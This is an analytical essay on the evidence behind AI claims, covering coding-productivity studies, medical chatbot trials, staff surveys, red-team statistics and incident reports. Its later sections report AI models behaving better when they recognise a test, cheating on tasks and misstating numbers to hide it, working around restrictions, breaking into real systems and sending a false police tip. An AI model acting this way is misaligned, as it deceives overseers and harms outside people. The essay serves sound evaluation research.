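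The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current models. The finding about self-reports may hold for longer, because better models do not make it easier to estimate how long a job would have taken without AI. But that finding rests on one small trial, and METR knew of no other study that had compared people's beliefs about AI's effect on their work with experimental measurements.

### More code, and somewhat more software

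Two larger studies in 2026 avoided the problem of self-reports by counting what programmers produced. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they go in. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of them.

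The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Those percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period. The number without human review rose from 11 to about 99, or 32% of the total, so the company was accepting about nine times as many of them.

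The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence that the extra code was not mostly worthless. But developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. With three times as many changes, a constant share also means three times as many reversals.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Their first measure was commits, the changes a programmer saves to a project. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines, raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

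According to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install. The gain shrank even more between writing code and releasing software for agents that work alongside a programmer, which IT Brew reports increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

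Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and release it, and AI cannot easily replace that effort. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. This is low, since an elasticity of zero means the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

A standard production formula gives a rough idea of what this means. If coding and the remaining human work matter equally, an assumption made here for simplicity, then an elasticity of 0.25 gives

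output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3).

Coding and other work both start at 1, so output does too. Raising coding by 180%, to 2.8, raises output to only about 1.24. Even unlimited coding would not raise output above 1.26 unless people also did more of the other work.

The study did not assign the tools at random. Developers may have adopted an AI agent just as a busy project began, when they would have written more code anyway. Matching similar developers reduces this problem but cannot remove it. However, the fall from 180% to 30% is hard to explain this way, because a busy project should also lead to more releases.

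These studies can all be right because they measure different things. METR measured how long someone took to finish a job chosen in advance, which matters to a manager with a fixed list of work. Pull requests and commits show how much code people produce, but they can also rise because programmers split their work into smaller pieces. Releases are closer to what a software company sells. App use is closer to the public benefit, although it also depends on demand, and people have limited time to spend on apps. A company could truthfully advertise the 180% figure, but a buyer who expected 180% more software would get much less.

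### What staff say about themselves

AI developers also publish figures about their own employees, who use the newest models heavily. In December 2025 Anthropic published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that Claude had made them about 50% more productive. The company also reported a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day. OpenAI said in October 2025 that nearly all its engineers used Codex, its coding agent, and that they merged 70% more pull requests each week.

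The 50% figure was the employees' own rating of themselves. The other two figures come from company records, but they have the same limits as any count of pull requests. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, points out that they measure the volume of output, not productivity in the strict sense. It also cites data from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but bugs per developer, review time and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the gains.

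Some of Anthropic's staff polls have been very small. According to METR (2026), those in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and one for Claude Mythos polled 130 people on Slack. Anthropic has also used staff surveys to help judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold, so errors in them can affect safety assessments as well as marketing.

METR suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate their gains because of how they understand the question. Suppose an engineer uses AI to do an important job in four hours instead of five. The engineer also uses it to build a data dashboard in one hour, which would have taken nine by hand and so would not have been worth building. The engineer has done 14 hours of work in five, which is 2.8 times as fast, but did the important job only 1.25 times as fast.

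Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, and asked separately about AI's effects on the speed and value of their work. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

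Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because knowing about the 2025 trial led them to lower their estimates.

The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people more interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. METR still thinks surveys are worth running, because they are cheap and can cover things that no experiment has measured. It recommends that AI companies define the question more carefully and ask managers how much more their teams contribute, instead of relying on employees to assess themselves.

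### Patients' stories

Health has become a prominent part of how AI developers promote their models. A patient who misjudges an AI tool can lose much more than the time a programmer might lose.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its livestream featured a woman who had recently received several cancer diagnoses, and her husband, who worked for OpenAI. She said she had given ChatGPT her biopsy results to have the medical terms explained, and had asked it to help her decide whether to have radiotherapy.

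Only she could say whether she felt better informed and more in control. But neither she nor OpenAI could know from her experience whether the decision about radiotherapy was right, or how often ChatGPT helps people in her position. Her husband's job was also a material connection, although it does not make her account untrue.

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it also promoted its health work with figures, saying that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week and that more than 260 doctors had helped develop the product. Like IBM's figures for Watson, these do not show how many users got better advice than they would have found elsewhere.

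With so many users, OpenAI could find plenty of striking stories even if such cases were very rare. If ChatGPT gave life-changing help to only one in a million of those users, there would be 230 such cases every week.

### Models that did well until people used them

In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led trial of whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. They note that accounts of people diagnosing themselves with AI are now common, and cite one about a child with chronic pain that 17 doctors had failed to explain.

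The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK. Each read about a patient, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache, and imagined being that patient at home. They then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

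The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

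The people without a chatbot chose the best action about as often as the people with one, and the people without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, when people described the symptoms in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user left important information out of the first message, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Doctors learn to ask for missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new cases.

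Users then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. When two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. In some cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, more often than the human participants did, and their results did little to predict which scenarios people would find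 hard.

A benchmark score can therefore mislead much as a grateful patient's story can, because the story omits users who got no help and the benchmark tests models without users. Someone who read only that the models identified 95% of conditions would expect far more from a chatbot than the participants got.

The trial has important limits. None of the participants was ill, and a frightened person might read a chatbot's answer more or less carefully than they did. The three models it tested all came out in 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether their users would also do better.

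#### A test can also be too harsh

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with written cases and reported that it failed to send people to hospital in 51.6% of emergencies, usually advising them to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, it often recommended less urgent care if a friend or relative in the scenario had played down the symptoms.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, disputed the first finding. The test behind it had made the system choose from four lettered answers and stopped it from asking questions or using some of its knowledge. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both in this exam format and as messages a patient might write. They concluded that the format caused the failures.

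The criticism is fair, because people do not consult chatbots through multiple-choice exams. But researchers wrote the patient-style messages, and they already knew which symptoms mattered, while many of the Oxford participants left those symptoms out. The study is good evidence that an artificial test can make a chatbot look worse than it is, but not of how well people would do with these newer models.

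### AI in Nairobi's clinics

OpenAI's strongest health evidence comes from AI Consult, Penda Health's tool for clinicians at its Nairobi clinics. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult used GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

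*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors judged the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18.

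OpenAI gave both percentages in its public account of the study. The company had also funded the research, chosen the doctors who judged the notes and helped analyse the results.

The clinicians were even more positive. All 36 who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial, though another 21 clinicians with access did not answer. Unlike METR's programmers, they seem to have been right that something had improved. But eight days after a visit, 3.8% of the patients Penda reached in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

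The doctors on the panel saw only the written notes, and AI Consult also encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some visits may have looked better mainly because the clinician had recorded more of what happened. The median visit also took longer, about 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it.

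Patients' satisfaction may be a poor measure of good care. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit by whether they got the medicine they thought they needed. A clinic that collected testimonials from patients like these could reward unnecessary prescriptions.

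#### Did patients get better?

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a second trial at Penda to answer that question, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

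Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Some clinics had contributed many more patients to one group than to the other, so the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. After this adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped a little or not at all, and a large benefit is unlikely.

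As in the first study, the notes improved. Reviewers more often found that a clinician with AI had recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient, and running the model cost about four cents. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in fewer than one case in five, which may be one reason patients' results changed so little. The researchers found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm, but warned that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. They estimated that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

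NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the work, leads with the better decisions and then explains that patients' short-term outcomes did not significantly change. Both statements are accurate, but the second deserves more weight because the researchers had chosen treatment failure as their main measure before they saw the results.

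WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* pairs the results with the story of Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi. While examining a baby, she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. With help from AI Consult, she referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said.

The trial does not contradict Njeri. If AI Consult catches one serious heart defect in every 5,000 patients, the AI group would have contained only about one such child. The trial might not have counted that child as a success, because a baby whose defect goes unnoticed can seem well two weeks later. A few well-documented cases like this are a good reason to run a longer study of rare conditions. But Njeri heard the sound herself, so it is hard to know what she would have done without the tool.

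### Trials of old models

The Oxford trial and both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Careful trials take time to plan, run and publish, so their results often come out after developers have released better models.

*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, November 2026) also tested GPT-4o, in a trial that compared two chatbots and ordinary care for dialysis patients in South Korea. After four weeks, patients whose chatbot used their own medical details reported less need for information about medicines and diet than patients with a general chatbot. But only 14 people in each group finished, and neither chatbot was significantly better than ordinary care. The main measure was also a self-report, so the trial cannot show whether anyone managed their diet better.

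Google tested one of its chatbots with 98 patients at one hospital, without a comparison group. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company paid for the study. Because it included only 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%.

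As of early December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have tested whether a model released that year helps members of the public make better medical decisions. People using today's models may do better than the Oxford participants did, because the models are much better. Good follow-up questions from a model might solve a large part of the problem. But higher benchmark scores are weak evidence that the problem has been solved, since the older models already scored well when tested without users.

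Developers could fairly quickly test whether ordinary people can get the right answer from a model capable of giving it. The Oxford trial used written scenarios and online volunteers, so a company could repeat it with each new model before release and publish the results for people with and without the chatbot. Such a trial would not show whether real patients recover faster.

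## The evidence behind safety claims, 2023 to 2026

Researchers in the Nairobi trials could show whether a tool helped by counting the patients who did better, but a developer who wants to show that a model is safe mostly has to point to things that did not happen. Developers make safety claims with almost every release, and the evidence they need depends on exactly what they claim.

Some statements compare a model with others, usually the developer's own. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping them misuse it, was low and similar to Opus 4.8's. Readers learn little from "similar" unless they know how safe Opus 4.8 was, since two models can share a serious flaw.

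In a threshold statement, a developer says that a model falls below a limit the developer has set. In July, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. Outsiders can check such a statement only if the company has explained what would count as close.

Incident statements describe something that went wrong. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It called the impact minimal. To support that claim, a company has to find all the incidents and learn how they affected people.

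A short label can also hide a mixed result. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the "medium" risk rating that OpenAI gave GPT-4o for persuasion. The model's voice mode had tested as low risk, and its text mode had only "marginally" crossed into medium. The label made the model sound riskier than some of the results did, but labels can also make a model sound safer than some of its results do.

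### What a clean test can rule out

If a developer sends a model 520 harmful requests, the number in the widely used AdvBench set, and the model refuses them all, its true failure rate may be zero or just too low to produce a failure in 520 attempts.

If the model fails on a share *p* of such requests, it passes any one of them with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, it passes all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

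(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When a test of *n* prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the bound is just under 0.6%, or about one in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce roughly 5,700 harmful answers. The model's true failure rate may well be much lower, but the test is too small to show it.

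The rule assumes that the attempts are independent, but test prompts often are not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that many prompts come from a few templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would be equivalent to only about 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise to roughly 1.1%.

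Published safety figures can be hard to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, which implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But the company collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. Kaur therefore could not calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

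A bigger problem arises if the prompts do not resemble real use. If a model gives dangerous advice only late in long conversations, and the developer tests it only with single questions, even a perfect score on ten million tests would put no upper bound on how often users see the failure.

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is partly by design, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking the chatbot. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so people outside the companies can't easily check how well the benchmarks imitate them.

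### A clean result against one failure

The same paper compares how much a clean test and a single harmful answer should each change someone's mind. A hypothetical tester runs 520 prompts to find out whether a model is the safer of two possible models or the worse one, which fails twice as often. The table converts Kaur's results into odds.

| Failure rate of the worse and safer model | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
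|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer model | 6.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer model | 1.5 to 1 for the worse model |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer model | 1.9 to 1 for the worse model |

A test that finds no failures is good evidence about common failures but of very little use for rare ones. A single failure is informative even when failures are very rare, because it nearly doubles the odds that the tester has the worse model.

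Kaur is right to stress that if the worse model fails 1% of the time, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is easy to misread, because both results favour the safer model. The worse model would fail about five times in 520 attempts, so even a single failure suggests that the model being tested is the safer one. A single failure counts against the model and is still weaker evidence than a clean result only when the worse model's failure rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

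Testing for rare harms takes many prompts. Kaur describes a regulator that has no initial view and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It would need 915 prompts without a failure if the worse model failed 1% of the time, but 92,097 if it failed 0.01% of the time.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence about a model's safety with fewer attempts than a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a team can break the safeguards of nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten safe ones. If the team fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is safe increase ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to raise the odds that much at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team could break 85% of safe models instead, its failure would raise the odds by only 50%.

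A developer can test its attackers' skill by having them attack a model it knows is unsafe. Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a test. Without one, the 1,000 hours that outsiders spent looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 are hard to interpret. The hours are also not independent trials, because an attacker who adjusts each message after seeing the last answer is making one long attempt.

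### Asking the staff

Some dangerous abilities are difficult to test with prompts. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that can automate AI research. By late 2025, its models scored so well on most of the company's tests for this ability that the tests could no longer show the models were below the threshold. The company began to rely on its employees' opinions. It asked seven researchers whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could completely automate the work of a junior colleague, and none thought it could.

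Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, again included a staff survey as evidence. The model would count as below the threshold if most respondents thought it could not do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. A majority is a poor standard here, because a model would pass easily even if four of 16 experts thought it could already replace a researcher, and a careful company would want to know what those four had seen.

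The survey for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, is the best documented. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected at the time that the company could not rule out the danger with tests and had gone ahead on the basis of a survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he still thought the release was justified and that other developers' procedures were worse.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer they could choose was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Eleven of the 16 employees chose it.

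Anthropic then contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the summary inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR's most important objection was that the answer options were too coarse. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, all 16 would have ticked "unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimous. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

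METR also thought the form might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Its title referred to the safety level that the survey was meant to rule in or out, and its key table had questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger. This could move the total in only one direction, as could the Bengaluru doctors' second look at their disagreements with Watson. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure.

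METR considered the small sample less important. But even if Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all had said no, about one in six of all staff could still have disagreed.

METR also doubted that people can answer such questions accurately, citing its own trial in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This objection is less damaging here than it would be in an advertisement, because if employees exaggerate what a model does for them, it will look more capable than it is and the company will be too cautious. The wording and the follow-up are more worrying because they make the model look less capable than it is.

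METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The record of public use is fairly strong evidence, but it didn't exist before the release.

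The review itself was not fully independent. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions.

#### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

Later in 2026, Anthropic polled more people about Claude Mythos. Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview also included examples of work in which the model fell short of Anthropic's research staff. Readers can judge such examples for themselves, which they cannot do with a survey answer. But human researchers make bad mistakes too, so a few failures do not show that a model could not do the job.

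Outside testers were also running out of tasks that were hard enough. Before the June release, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Later that month, METR (2026) stated that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. A reader who sees an outside evaluation in a system card could easily assume that it verifies compliance.

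The newest model in the series is Mythos 5.2, from November. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. The evidence again included a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

By then the argument had moved to how much AI was speeding up research. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR had warned that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing anyone, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. A few days before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR used much fuller internal information to estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites that estimate and disputes Anthropic's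 decision that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold.

### What the biology experts thought

The Mythos 5.2 system card also contains testimony about biological risk. Anthropic gave experts demanding scientific scenarios and access to the model. According to results Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In a second scenario, 14 of 16 said the same.

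Like METR's programmers, these experts were estimating how they would have done without AI. A comparison group would have been a better guide.

The graders who read the finished plans also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. But they gave no plan more than three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic added that the model overestimated how original its ideas were and often cited research that was only loosely relevant.

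The low feasibility scores are probably the most useful part of this evidence, because the graders were judging an actual plan. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, but wanted to know what score would have counted as reaching it.

### Results without conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, had similarly argued in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not explain how their published test results supported their claims that their models were not too dangerous.

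OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on most of them. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why these scores meant o3 had not reached that point. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human experts' scores. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its level of concern and often pointed out that it was less capable than Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman noted that a weaker model can still be dangerous.

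A second complaint was that the companies did not try hard enough to get good results from their models, so the tests underestimated what the models could do. On part of one research benchmark, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at each task in a research test and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. A customer can usually try again, so the higher score is closer to what the model can do in practice.

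One defence of the companies was that ordinary tests leave out things that real work requires, such as remembering what happened weeks ago. If so, a model can do very well on a test and still be of limited use to an attacker, and it makes sense to set the thresholds high. This argument is reasonable, but it does not answer the main criticism, because a company that accepts it could still say so in the report and explain which result would change its mind.

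Anthropic's later reports are better in this respect. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, divides its case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, some with further claims beneath them, and gives a degree of confidence for most. It rates some possibilities "very unlikely" and others only "somewhat unlikely". Its limitations section warns that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. A critic can now challenge a particular step in the argument, as METR did with the staff survey.

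But readers often still cannot tell what result would have led to a different decision. Samadi notes that Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework similarly allows for an overall judgement of all the evidence. Some judgement is unavoidable when the technology changes every few months, but developers could still publish, before each round of tests, a result that would count as crossing the threshold in that round.

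Basic reporting is also still incomplete. Kaur reviewed nine safety documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate for which the exact numbers of failures and trials were both available. The proposed reporting standards would require developers to report more.

### Models that notice they are being tested

These tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as with users. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use even when it did not say so. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought this was not yet distorting the results much, but expected later models to be better at spotting tests and less likely to mention it.

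Anthropic now looks for awareness of being tested inside the model, using tools that read some of its internal states. A second AI system then scores each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

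Readers know how often the model's suspicion affected its choices, but not whether the model then behaved better or worse, or by how much.

In an independent experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it.

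If every test were that easy to recognise, a developer would report about a fifth of the true cheating rate. But this result came from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice called it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so it does not always behave well when tested. At one point it disguised its cheating by misstating the numbers in its own code, and peralice at first suspected a fault in the software that had flagged it.

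A model that thinks its situation isn't real may also behave worse, taking risks it would otherwise avoid. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

By the rule of three, 520 clean answers therefore put an upper bound on the failure rate only in situations that look to the model like those 520 tests. Testers could partly address this by replaying real users' requests, with permission, or by checking what models do in ordinary use.

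### What one report of harm can show

Regulators take notice when doctors report a rare injury in several people who took the same drug, even without a trial. Suppose a form of liver failure normally affects one person in a million each year, and doctors report three cases among the first 10,000 people to take a new drug for a year. Only 0.01 cases would be expected, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The reports do not give a reliable rate, because other cases may have gone unreported and the patients may have had something else in common, but they give the regulator good reason to order a proper study. Three letters of praise could not be equally strong evidence that the drug never harms the liver.

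AI incidents can be even clearer, because there is often a complete record of what the model did. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. No trial is needed to establish whether the model caused this. One such record is enough to disprove a claim that a model never contacts real organisations without permission. Causation is harder to establish when a chatbot's conversations may have contributed to someone's illness or death, and courts are now considering that question.

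The false tip also shows why "minimal impact" is weak reassurance. The tip probably did very little damage because it went to spam, but that was luck. The same behaviour could have done much more harm if a detective had acted on the tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's October report found that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which seems more appropriate to the behaviour than to the damage.

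The reliability of a company's statement about incidents also depends on how well it has searched for them. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January.

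Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding them again is some evidence that the method works, but a search that catches only half of all break-ins would find all four about 6% of the time. These four may also be easier to spot than any that remain, because earlier searches had found them too.

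Outsiders found another case after the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is about one run in five, so it was unlikely to be a fluke. The result does not show how often a model with its safeguards on would do the same for an ordinary customer.

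These reports changed Anthropic's assessment of the overall risk from misaligned behaviour, which it had rated "very low" in July. After disclosing the incidents, it raised the rating to "low" in the September system card for Mythos 5.1. Thousands of customers had used its models without trouble in the meantime, but their experience gave Anthropic no comparable reason to lower the rating.

Counting incidents is a bad way to compare companies. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. A popular model will also attract more complaints than an obscure one with the same failure rate.

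### Comparing how often models cheat

A fairer comparison gives every model the same tasks and counts all the results. In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
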